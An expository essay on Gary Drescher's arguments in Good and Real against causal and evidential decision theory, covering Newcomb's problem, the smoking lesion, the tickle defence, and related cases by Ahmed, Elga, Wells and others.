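# Gary Drescher's critique of evidential decision theory and medical Newcomb cases

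## Evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and the smoking case

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher tries to reconcile a purely mechanical, even deterministic universe with consciousness, choice and ethics. In two chapters on choice, he criticizes the two main philosophical accounts of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), whose defenders had by then been arguing for almost thirty years. He argues against CDT that a person can reasonably act for the sake of something her act does not cause. He also argues, against EDT, that a mere correlation between an act and an outcome does not give her a reason to act for the sake of that outcome.

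### Two rules for choosing

EDT and CDT both tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act, but EDT and CDT disagree about what sort of dependence counts.

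EDT uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

Here A is an act, O ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(O) is the utility of O. P(O | A), the probability of O given A, is P(O and A) divided by P(A). It measures how strongly the agent would expect O if she learned that she was going to do A. The rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and makes no use of causation. Its defenders consider this a merit, since conditional probability is much better understood than causation.

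CDT puts a causal probability in the same place:

U(A) = Σ P(A > O) × u(O)

"A > O" means "if the agent were to do A, O would come about". In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that a rational person asks of each act she considers what would come about if she did it. In *Causal decision theory* (first published in 1981), Lewis (1988) thinks the versions of CDT share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis. His own version sorts the possibilities by how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. It weights each possibility K by its unconditional probability, so that U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K). This form is usually easier to calculate with than the counterfactual one.

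The two probabilities correspond to two ways of supposing something, which Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. If we suppose that Nazi Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using them, since we know he never did. But if we ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. EDT supposes acts in the first way, as news to fit in with everything else one believes, while CDT supposes them in the second way, by asking what would happen if one performed them.

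### Newcomb's problem

Evidential and causal decision theory agree on most everyday choices, because an act is usually evidence only for the things it causes. They disagree on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

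| | Million in opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let utility equal dollars. EDT then gives:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. With these prizes, it would recommend one box for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

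For CDT, the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant because the agent's choice can't change whether the million is in the box. If p is her probability that it is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the people who left with a thousand never had a million in front of them to take. They also ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend would advise taking both whether the box was full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. Schwarz mentions an odd consequence of EDT, which goes back to Brian Skyrms. A follower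 of EDT would pay not to learn what the box contains, because once she knew, she would take both under EDT, and people who take both mostly find the box empty.

None of this has settled the matter. People have different intuitions about Newcomb's problem, so a critic of EDT who appeals to them will persuade only those who already take two boxes.

### The smoking lesion

Causal decision theorists therefore looked for a case with the same structure in which nearly everybody would share their verdict, and found it in medicine. The best-known example is the smoking lesion. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers had far more cancer than non-smokers, tobacco companies falsely suggested, as Schwarz recounts, that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The problem is what a person should do if she believes this suggestion.

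Suppose half of all people carry the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of the non-carriers, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, so within each group smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100.

EDT needs the probability of cancer given each act. Out of 100 people, 40 are carriers who smoke and 10 are non-carriers who smoke, so a smoker has an 80% chance of carrying the gene. By the same count an abstainer has a 20% chance. Hence:

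- P(cancer | smoking) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- P(cancer | abstaining) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- V(smoking) = 1 − 74 = −73
- V(abstaining) = −26

EDT appears to imply that she should abstain. CDT uses her probability of cancer before she chooses, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, because her choice will not affect it. The expected utility is then −49 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, and the difference is the pleasure of smoking.

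Almost everyone thinks CDT is right about this case. The agent who abstains gives up something she enjoys and gets no protection in return. If she has the gene, abstaining only avoids a sign of it. Lewis calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news". It also looks bad for EDT that it gives the same advice whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates it, provided the conditional probabilities are the same. On these figures, followers of EDT would have quit even if they believed the tobacco companies' story, although the companies had assumed that customers who believed it would go on smoking.

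Huw Price's version replaces cigarettes with chocolate. Researchers find that an early bodily state that leads to migraine also makes people want chocolate, and that eating chocolate doesn't bring on the migraine. Price's sufferer, whom *Egan and Agents* names Coco, should take this as good news and keep eating chocolate, but EDT seems to imply that he should stop.

Abstainers in the smoking case do better on average than smokers, just as one-boxers do better than two-boxers. If doing better on average were enough to justify taking one box, it would also justify giving up cigarettes, even though they are harmless in this case. Anyone who defends both one-boxing and smoking, as Drescher does, therefore has to find a difference between the cases.

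Andy Egan later used the same method against CDT. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. CDT recommends pressing because it uses his current, low probability of being a psychopath. Most people think he shouldn't press, and EDT also recommends against it.

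### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT accept that the agent should smoke and deny that their theory implies otherwise. They argue that the calculation above leaves out something the agent knows. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s.

The argument starts by asking how the gene gets people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving. But a craving is something a person can notice, and she can notice it before she decides. If she feels it, she already has her bad news about the gene. Acting on the craving tells her nothing further, and resisting it does not take the news back. In the technical phrase, the craving screens off the act from the disease:

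P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving and abstaining) = P(cancer | craving)

In the earlier example, suppose that 80% of carriers and 20% of other people have the craving, and that people smoke if they have it and abstain if they don't, apart from rare lapses unrelated to the gene. The population statistics are then practically unchanged. An agent who notices the craving now puts her chance of carrying the gene at 80% and her chance of cancer at 74%. Her chance of cancer stays at 74% whether she smokes or abstains, because abstaining would be a lapse, and lapses are no more common among people without the gene. So smoking is worth 1 − 74 = −73 and abstaining is worth −74. The value of smoking is the same as before, but abstaining was previously worth −26 because most people who abstained had no craving. An agent who notices no craving has a 26% risk either way, so for her smoking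 is worth −25 and abstaining is worth −26. In both cases EDT now recommends smoking, by the same margin of 1 as CDT.

Eells generalised the idea so that it would not depend on a literal sensation. Huttegger (2023) explains the reasoning in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A common cause can lead a rational person to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. Jeffrey focused on the end of deliberation, when the agent acts on her final beliefs and desires and her choice can add nothing to them.

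In this general form the defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT tells her to take both. Eells welcomed that result. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Eells's book, Jeffrey also thought that CDT gave the right answer. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains a related argument by José Luis Bermúdez that in realistic cases the agent can find out whatever there is to know about the prediction before she chooses, so the two theories never disagree. Losing the recommendation to take one box is a considerable drawback for anyone who is attracted to EDT because of it.

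It may not work even if its assumptions are granted. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent leans step by step towards whichever act currently looks better. The correlation between her act and the state of the world fades as she becomes surer of what she will do. In Newcomb's problem an undecided agent still sees a strong correlation, so she leans towards one box. This weakens the correlation until the two acts have equal value, and she stops there, undecided. Huttegger offers a model of deliberation that removes this obstacle, but claims only a limited reconciliation. The theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

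In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed uses the defence more narrowly, to show that the medical cases are not counterexamples to EDT. He assumes that the gene causes smoking only through the agent's present beliefs and desires, and that she knows enough about these for her choice to give her no further evidence about them. Bas van Fraassen had suggested a gene that acts later, affecting whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is not evidence of the gene.

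Schwarz, in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, accepts that reply and attacks the premise about self-knowledge. Ahmed suggests that an agent who did not know her own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because decision theory requires her to choose the act that is in fact best given her beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to report any of them. Deliberation will not always supply the missing knowledge either, because smoking is still bad news while she is making up her mind, and once she is certain that she will smoke, she has nothing left to decide.

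With the utilities used here, the defence requires the agent to have quite a lot of self-knowledge. Cancer is a hundred times as bad as smoking is good, so EDT recommends smoking only if P(cancer | smoking) exceeds P(cancer | abstaining) by less than one percentage point. The original gap was 48 points. An agent with a decent but imperfect sense of her own cravings could easily be left with a gap of two or three points, and EDT would again recommend abstaining.

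Schwarz also constructs a case, "Smoking Lesion 2", to show that the correlation can survive among people who all choose rationally by EDT's standard. Carriers of the gene want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither, so EDT recommends that they smoke, and they do. People without the gene want to smoke only a little. The agent is one of these, but she does not know it. If she abstains, she can be confident that she lacks the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining, although smoking would do her no harm. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. It seems strange that someone could fail to notice whether she had an overwhelming desire, and Ahmed could fairly call the case unrealistic. Schwarz replies that a theory of rational choice should give the right advice in any situation we can coherently describe, realistic or not.

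Howard Sobel's objection would stand even if every agent knew her own mind perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his conclusion that where EDT gives the right recommendation, it does not give it for the right reason. The smoker's reason for not abstaining should presumably be that abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer, but on the tickle defence her reason is that she already has the evidence about her cancer risk that her choice would otherwise give her.

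## 2006: acting for the sake of what one does not cause

### Choice as a computation

Drescher's case against CDT starts from the question of how anyone can choose in a deterministic world. In the book, Drescher describes choice as a mechanical process in which the agent examines statements about what would be the case if she took each action, then selects an action according to which outcome she prefers. Because she actually goes through this process, she really does choose even though the result was already determined, just as a motor really does exert force even though its motion was already determined.

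Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrates this with a simulated world. The program specifies how the world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one history is possible. A creature in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left, so it moves right. It was always going to move right, but it does so because of this calculation, and it avoids the fall partly because it considered the possibility of falling.

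A fatalist in the same position would reason that the future is already what it is, so there is no point in doing anything in particular. Fatalists would get less fruit, so anyone designing creatures to achieve their goals would make them choosers, and Drescher expects natural selection to favour choosers too. The fatalist is right that nobody can alter the future, but wrong to infer that acting is futile. A commenter on the published transcript thought that even calling the future "inalterable" conceded too much, because the laws and the past rule out a different act without making that act impossible in itself. The commenter added that Drescher's main argument survives this correction, and it does, because he needs only the claim that a determined event can still depend on a choice.

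The agent's reasoning therefore relies on a relation between an act and what would be true if she did it. Drescher calls this the "would be if" relation, or subjunctive relation. Usually it holds because the act would cause the outcome, as when the creature gets its fruit by moving right. Drescher intends his next example to show that the relation can hold without causation.

### The raised hand

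Suppose the universe is deterministic, so that only one history can follow from its total state at any moment. Drescher defines a predicate that is true of a total state just in case the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being raised a billion years later. Call such a state a hand-raising state. Now suppose that, on a whim, he would like the state of the universe a billion years ago to have been a hand-raising state. He need only raise his hand. The laws allow the ancient state only one continuation, so if his hand goes up, that state must have been a hand-raising state. If he would rather it had not been one, he need only keep his hand down.

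He has not changed the past, which was always the same, and he hasn't caused it, since causes come before their effects. But he can't reasonably raise his hand and expect the ancient state to have been one that leads to a lowered hand. Drescher concludes that he has exactly as much choice about whether the ancient state was one that leads to a raised hand as he has about whether to raise it. The position of his hand was also settled a billion years ago, and he can still choose that. Someone who shared his whim but kept her hand down because nobody can change the past would give up something she wanted for no good reason.

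This shows at most that someone can still choose an event that was settled in advance. A causalist can agree and still object that the choice causes the hand's position but not the ancient state. The disagreement is then about how to read "would". If Drescher raised his hand, we can ask what would be the case if he had lowered it. On David Lewis's standard account, we should imagine a world with the same past, including the ancient state, until just before the act. Then a small miracle happens, perhaps a single neuron firing differently, and the hand goes down. Drescher instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. He mentions the accounts of Lewis and Judea Pearl, but says only that they may not be the right ones for making choices. He offers no formal theory to replace them, and describes his examples as intuition pumps.

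Both readings conflict with the natural thought that, if we had acted differently, no law of nature would have been broken and the beginning of the universe would have been the same. Gallow has proposed a theory of counterfactuals designed to keep both parts of this thought, but Schwarz is not convinced that it succeeds.

### Newcomb's problem as the same case

Drescher's version of the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and her surroundings a few minutes before she chooses. It then runs a simulation faster than real time to predict what she will do. He admits this is physically implausible, but thinks it is logically possible as long as the simulation does not have to simulate itself. This is one reason the box is opaque. If the agent could see the result of the simulation, the simulation would have to predict its own result to predict her choice.

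Drescher argues for taking one box as follows. The chooser takes the opaque box alone if and only if the state of the world at the time of the snapshot was one that leads to her taking it alone. This is the same kind of predicate as in the hand-raising example, with a different act and a more recent past. The predictor put the million in the box if and only if the state was of that kind. So the million would be there if she took one box, and she can take one box for the sake of the million, although she neither puts it there nor changes whether it is there. Drescher extends the reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that two equally competent players should each cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation, even though neither can cause the other to cooperate.

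Drescher thinks causal decision theory repeats the fatalist's mistake. The two-boxer reasons like the student who gave up studying because he would either pass or fail. According to Drescher, both infer that because the outcome is settled, it would be the same whatever they did.

But under CDT, the student should study because studying helps cause a pass, and the agent should take both boxes because taking only one does nothing to cause the million. Both recommendations depend on causal influence, which the fatalist disregards. Drescher's comparison should therefore persuade only someone who has already accepted from the raised-hand example that an outcome can depend on an act in the relevant way without being an effect of it.

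### Why the one-boxers are rich

Drescher also makes the one-boxers' usual point that they end up richer, which philosophers call the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. According to Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, stating the argument in terms of expected returns doesn't help, because an act's expected return is just its value according to EDT, and the causalist denies that this is what matters. The better version is that one-boxers are richer and the best explanation for this is that they choose rationally.

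Wells rejects that explanation, developing a reply that goes back to Gibbard and Harper. In Wells's example, an observer looks at each person the day before and puts a million in the opaque box if the person's eyes seem to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and almost always gets a million. Green, who doesn't, takes both and almost always gets a thousand. Blue is much richer but leaves a thousand dollars behind every time, while Green could not have done any better. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are rich for the same reason as Blue. The predictor tends to offer a million to people with brains like theirs.

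Drescher answers that, on the two-boxer's view, Newcomb's problem is like an exam on which only wrong answers earn points, so that a rational person does badly and can only lament her rationality. But unlike the person taking that exam, the agent in Newcomb's problem knows how the rewards are assigned and can take this into account when she chooses.

Even if Green knows how the observer fills the box, Green should still take both, since nothing Green does with the boxes would have made Green's eyes blue. Knowing the rule helps only if what earns the reward depends on the choice. Drescher thinks it does in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards the choice itself, as the simulation predicts it. For Wells, the prediction and the brain property behind it are circumstances the agent can't control, like eye colour. So the fact that one-boxers end up richer can't settle the dispute independently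 of the raised-hand example.

Wells also constructs a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has already forecast her choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor forecast that she would take the box for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor forecast that she would pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. Looking at the light is free, but deciding without looking costs $2,000.

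Suppose the predictor never errs. If the agent sees that the light is on, paying for the box would show that it contains the cheque, so EDT values paying at $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. If a follower of EDT looks, she therefore pays in either case and loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays the fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Unequal opportunities can't explain this difference, because the coin gave everyone the same chance of the cheque.

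The case is a problem for EDT, but perhaps not for Drescher. The coin toss determined the contents independently of anything the agent would do. Once the light is on, paying is strong evidence of a cheque, but there is no obvious reason to say the cheque would be there if she paid.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed later used an example very similar to the raised hand to argue directly against CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of an article published in 2014, Suzie believes that the world is deterministic and that she is nevertheless free to choose. She must accept one of two bets, the first by raising her hand and the second by lowering it. Both bets concern whether the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

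| | The past determines a lowered hand | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, and raising her hand pays more whether or not the past determined that she would lower it, so according to CDT she should raise it. But she knows in advance that if she raises it, she will lose a dollar, because the past did not determine that she would lower it, and that if she lowers it, she will win a dollar.

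Ahmed reports that everyone he tried this on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower the hand. The causalists among them denied that CDT recommends raising it. One argument for this is that two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible, so Suzie should ignore them. Ahmed replies that CDT can't ignore them, because it evaluates each act while holding the past fixed as it actually was. Another argument is that Suzie's act does influence the distant past. But then, if determinism is true, every other act would influence it too, and Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

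Strict determinism isn't necessary. Suppose the laws make some fact about the distant past 20% likely if she raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. If she raises it, she wins $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 if it does not. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if the fact holds and loses $3 if it does not. CDT still recommends raising, which loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents. This fits Drescher's remark that his conclusions need only a world that is "deterministic enough".

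Ahmed therefore supports Drescher's claim that it can be reasonable to choose an act for the sake of a past that the act doesn't cause, but not Drescher's explanation of why. Ahmed defends EDT, which implies that Suzie should lower her hand simply because doing so would be conclusive evidence that she wins. Cian Dorr is closer to Drescher. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* presents Dorr as defending the view that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if we had acted differently. A version of CDT that uses such counterfactuals also implies that Suzie should lower her hand.

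Schwarz is unpersuaded, and thinks the example's force comes largely from how Ahmed tells the story. If the person offering the bets settles them by looking at Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on her hand, and even CDT implies that she should lower it. The same is true if the bet is that the past was such as to make her lower her hand. That proposition implies that she lowers it, so she can make it false by raising it. A proper test needs a proposition purely about the ancient state of the world. Suppose an agent badly wants the ancient state to have been one that would lead to a lowered hand under a particular system of laws, and she also enjoys raising her hand. Schwarz is inclined to say that she should raise it. Lowering it would bring about nothing good, and even if the past were as she wished, that would not be because of her.

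Drescher's predicate has the same ambiguity. If "the laws of physics" in its definition means whatever laws turn out to hold, a causalist can agree that he controls whether the predicate is true, and the example does not conflict with CDT. If the phrase refers to one particular set of laws, the example does conflict with CDT, but Schwarz's doubt also applies to the example.

### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

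Schwarz finds another of Ahmed's cases much harder for CDT. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) combines that case with a version of the bet on the past. In the first of Elga's two problems, the agent has good evidence for a deterministic theory D and cares only about affirming truths and denying falsehoods. She affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it, so it seems obvious that she should raise it. In the second problem, H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. She very much wants H to be true, and she slightly prefers not to raise her hand. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million and a lowered hand in place of the extra thousand, so a causalist should say she ought to keep her hand down.

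Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can give both answers. The theories in question value an act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent does it, and they include EDT and the best-known versions of CDT. Write P_raise and P_lower for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and that she doesn't. The proof can then run as follows:

- P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H). If D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 led to this under D, so H is true.
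- P_lower(H) ≤ P_lower(not D). If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false.
- P_lower(not D) < P_raise(D), if raising her hand is right in the first problem.
- P_raise(H) ≤ P_lower(H), if keeping it down is right in the second problem, however much she cares about H and however little about her hand.

Together these give P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_lower(H) ≤ P_lower(not D) < P_raise(D), which would make P_raise(D) less than itself. Elga also shows that if an agent is more than 50% confident of D, her probability for at least one of D and H must depend on which act she supposes.

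This helps Drescher because it shows that letting the past vary isn't arbitrary. Anyone who values acts in this way and is confident of a deterministic theory has to let either the past or the laws vary with the act. If the laws stay fixed, the agent should raise her hand in both problems, in the second for the sake of H. Elga mentions this option and suggests that we might tolerate its verdict on the second problem because the agent's desires are so eccentric. But as a causal decision theorist, he doesn't adopt it or any of the alternatives. Another option is to deny that these are genuine decisions. Schwarz leans towards the similar view that there is no fact about what the agent should do in such cases. On that view, Drescher couldn't rely on the raised-hand example either.

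Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by rejecting the proof's assumption that the agent starts both problems with the same probabilities. Fusco treats the laws of nature as an extremely accurate predictor and uses Skyrms's model of deliberation. As the agent becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she also becomes more confident that the laws predict it. Deliberation leads her towards different acts in the two problems, so she need not have the same probabilities in both, and the inequalities no longer form a chain.

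Fusco accepts the correspondence between act and past that Drescher relies on, but uses it only to update the agent's beliefs while she deliberates. When the agent then compares her acts, she holds fixed her probabilities for everything she cannot causally affect. She may come to expect that the past matches her act, but she never acts for the sake of that match.

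## 2006: why a correlation does not make an act a means

Drescher's subjunctive relation has to be wider than causation and narrower than correlation. It justifies taking one box for the sake of a million dollars that the agent's choice does not cause to be there. It should not also justify giving up smoking, which is a harmless pleasure in the smoking lesion problem, for the sake of lacking a gene. In the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, Drescher says that his book "sketches what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". He calls an act a means to a goal if it makes sense to do it for the sake of that goal, and his modification is that an act does not become a means just by being good news. He therefore sides with the causalists on the smoking lesion.

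### The smoking lesion beside Newcomb's problem

The two cases match at almost every point.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The agent's state at the time of the snapshot | The gene |
| What it leads to in her behaviour | Taking one box or both | Smoking or abstaining |
| What else it leads to | The prediction, and so the million or an empty box | Cancer or health |
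| Small gain | An extra $1,000 | The pleasure of smoking |
| Act that is good news | Taking one box | Abstaining |

For a causalist they are the same problem. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, shows how to reach the causalist's verdict using EDT's own formula. Draw one arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. Then add a further cause of smoking, the agent's intervention, with no arrow leading into it. Her options are now the interventions and not the acts themselves. Nothing in the diagram causes the intervention, so it carries no news about the gene:

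P(cancer | intervene to smoke) = P(cancer | intervene to abstain)

She can now choose whichever option is the best news, as an evidentialist would, and she smokes. The intervention in effect removes the causal arrow from the gene to smoking.

This is also a modified evidentialism, but it gives Drescher only one of the two results he wants. In Newcomb's problem the intervention removes the arrow from the agent's earlier state to her choice. Her choice is then no evidence about the million, so she takes both boxes. Drescher also has his own reason to reject the intervention. In his deterministic world a choice is a computation fully caused by earlier events, and nothing intervenes from outside. But if he keeps the arrow from the earlier state, he needs some other reason to disregard the arrow from the gene.

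### What the predictor tracks and the gene does not

Drescher's argument for taking one box goes from the agent's act to her earlier state, and from that state to the million. The step from act to state also works in the smoking case, because she abstains if and only if her earlier state was one that leads to abstaining. But the step from state to outcome fails there, because a state can lead to abstaining either when the person has no craving or when she has one and decides against acting on it. In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 people who abstained were carriers.

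The difference between the two cases lies more in how the correlation comes about than in how strong it is. EDT would still recommend taking one box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and we could make the gene's correlation strong by stipulating that 99% of carriers smoke and 99% of other people don't. Suppose two people have the same gene and the same craving, and differ only in what they conclude when they think about whether to smoke. One smokes and the other abstains, but they have the same risk of cancer. Now suppose two people differ only in how their reasoning about the boxes will end. Drescher's predictor simulates that reasoning, so it predicts different choices for them, and only the one who takes one box finds a million.

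This suggests testing whether the correlation persists among people who do the act to get the outcome, which yields both of his verdicts. If someone takes one box to get the million, a simulation of her will show that, and the million will be there. But people who give up smoking in order to lack the gene are just as likely to have it as anyone else with their cravings.

The test is less decisive when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that everyone with a certain lesion smokes and gets cancer, and that nobody else smokes or gets cancer. Then no two people have the same lesion but reach different conclusions. If we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as Drescher does with the raised hand, a smoker who had abstained would have had no lesion. Someone might reply that the lesion is outside the part of the brain that reasons and affects that part by sending hormones. We can imagine the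 hormones failing to arrive, but it is hard to imagine a brain reaching a different decision from the one it reaches. However, if the hormones can fail to arrive, the correlation is no longer perfect.

Drescher therefore seems committed to saying that abstaining is a means to health in this extreme case. That may be tolerable, because a lesion that determines the outcome of every deliberation is very different from a taste for cigarettes. The ordinary verdict is so compelling partly because we picture a carrier who could either smoke or abstain.

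*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a harder case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box according to whether the agent has a gene correlated with taking both boxes. The predictor does little except translate genes into money, so we can leave it out of the causal diagram. The diagram then has the same structure as the smoking lesion, or Eliezer Yudkowsky's version with chewing gum and throat abscesses, with the missing million in place of the illness. The post nevertheless assumes that most of its readers would take one box. It suggests that people may treat the medical cases differently because of some further, unstated intuition.

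By the test above, the agent should take both boxes here, unless the gene affects how people reason about such problems and not just what they like. There are many intermediate cases, since a predictor might use a person's genes, their upbringing, a brain scan from that morning, or a full simulation, each of which captures more of what leads to the choice than the one before. Drescher has a good reason for separating the two original cases, but the difference it identifies is a matter of degree, while the word "means" suggests that an act either is a means or isn't.

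With the standard prizes, taking one box gives up a sure $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, so reasoning her way to one box rather than two only has to raise that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose a predictor uses genes 99% of the time and an accurate simulation the remaining 1%. Her genes are the same whichever way she reasons, so only the simulation affects the comparison. It raises her chance of the million by one percentage point, which makes one box worth $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 more than both.

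### Crossing the road

Suppose someone crosses a road only when it is safe, so the road is clear whenever she crosses. If a lorry is approaching, she can't infer from this correlation that crossing would make the road safe.

This case is less of a problem for EDT than it may seem. Under EDT, she has to use all her evidence, including the sight of the lorry, and an accident is very likely given that there is a lorry and she crosses. EDT goes wrong only if she is so certain of her own reliability that she would sooner doubt that there was a lorry than doubt that her crossing was safe.

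The case is more of a threat to Drescher's own relation. In the raised-hand example, he held the laws fixed and worked back from the act to what the past would have been. If the pedestrian's habit is reliable enough, the same reasoning leads from her crossing to a clear road. He needs to block that inference while keeping the one from taking one box to the million. Her crossing is correlated with a clear road because she looks first and decides based on what she sees. If she crossed in order to make the road clear, she would be ignoring what she saw, and her past record would no longer be a guide to whether the road was clear. The raised-hand example doesn't rule out relying on the correlation in this way, because it doesn't specify which regularities an agent may hold fixed when she imagines acting differently.

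A correlation can mislead even when act and outcome have no common cause. In an example from Stern, two separate genetic conditions make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, finds smoking unpleasant and badly wants to avoid cancer. Because either condition would explain his shortness, evidence against one is evidence for the other. If he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, so he is more likely to have the cancer gene.

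Suppose half the population has each gene, independently, and people are short if they have at least one. With the earlier rates (80% against 20% for smoking, 90% against 10% for cancer), the chance of cancer among short people is about 54% for smokers and 77% for abstainers. Unless Muggsy knows more about himself, under EDT he should take up a habit he dislikes because it would be reassuring. But if he forced himself to smoke for this reason, he would have the same genes as before, so smoking is not a means to health for him either.

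### What self-knowledge gives the evidentialist

An evidentialist can answer that a smoker who knows her own cravings already has the evidence about her genes that smoking would give her, so EDT lets her smoke. If that is right, evidentialists and Drescher agree that she should smoke, and they may also agree about Newcomb's problem. Drescher's predictor simulates the agent's whole state, including much that she can't observe. Suppose she knows her beliefs and desires and expects to take both boxes, with a small chance of a lapse. In the smoking case, lapses were no more common among people without the gene. But the simulation foresees lapses, so taking one box would still be strong evidence of the million, and EDT recommends it, as Drescher does.

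Some disagreement remains when the agent's self-knowledge is incomplete, since a gap of two percentage points in her cancer risk is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. Drescher thinks the gap gives her no reason to abstain, because she would have the same gene whatever she decided. Stern builds this gap into the smoking case by stipulating that the correlation persists given everything the agent knows. Evidentialists can call such cases unrealistic, but then their agreement with Drescher depends on a fact about human psychology that his verdict doesn't require.

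### A million in plain view

The two views differ completely when the agent can see what she is acting for. In Drescher's transparent-boxes problem, the predictor simulates what she would do if she saw a million dollars in the large box. The predictor puts the million there if the simulated agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent then looks and sees the million.

The problem stays coherent because the predictor simulates only what she would do if she saw the million, and that has one answer. A predictor that tried to foresee her actual choice could run into trouble. If she would take one box when the million was there and both when it wasn't, either prediction would come true. If she would do the opposite, either prediction would turn out false.

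Under EDT, she should take both boxes. She sees the million, so it is there whatever she does, and taking both is worth $1,001,000 while taking one is worth $1,000,000. (This assumes the predictor has at least a slight chance of error. If it were infallible, nobody would ever see the million and take both, and the conditional probability would be undefined.) She should also take both under CDT. Drescher says she should take only the large box. He argues that if she were to take both, her earlier state would have been one that leads her to take both when she sees the million, and the predictor would have left the box empty. He accepts the odd consequence that if she took both, the box would not contain the million, even though it does contain it and that cannot change.

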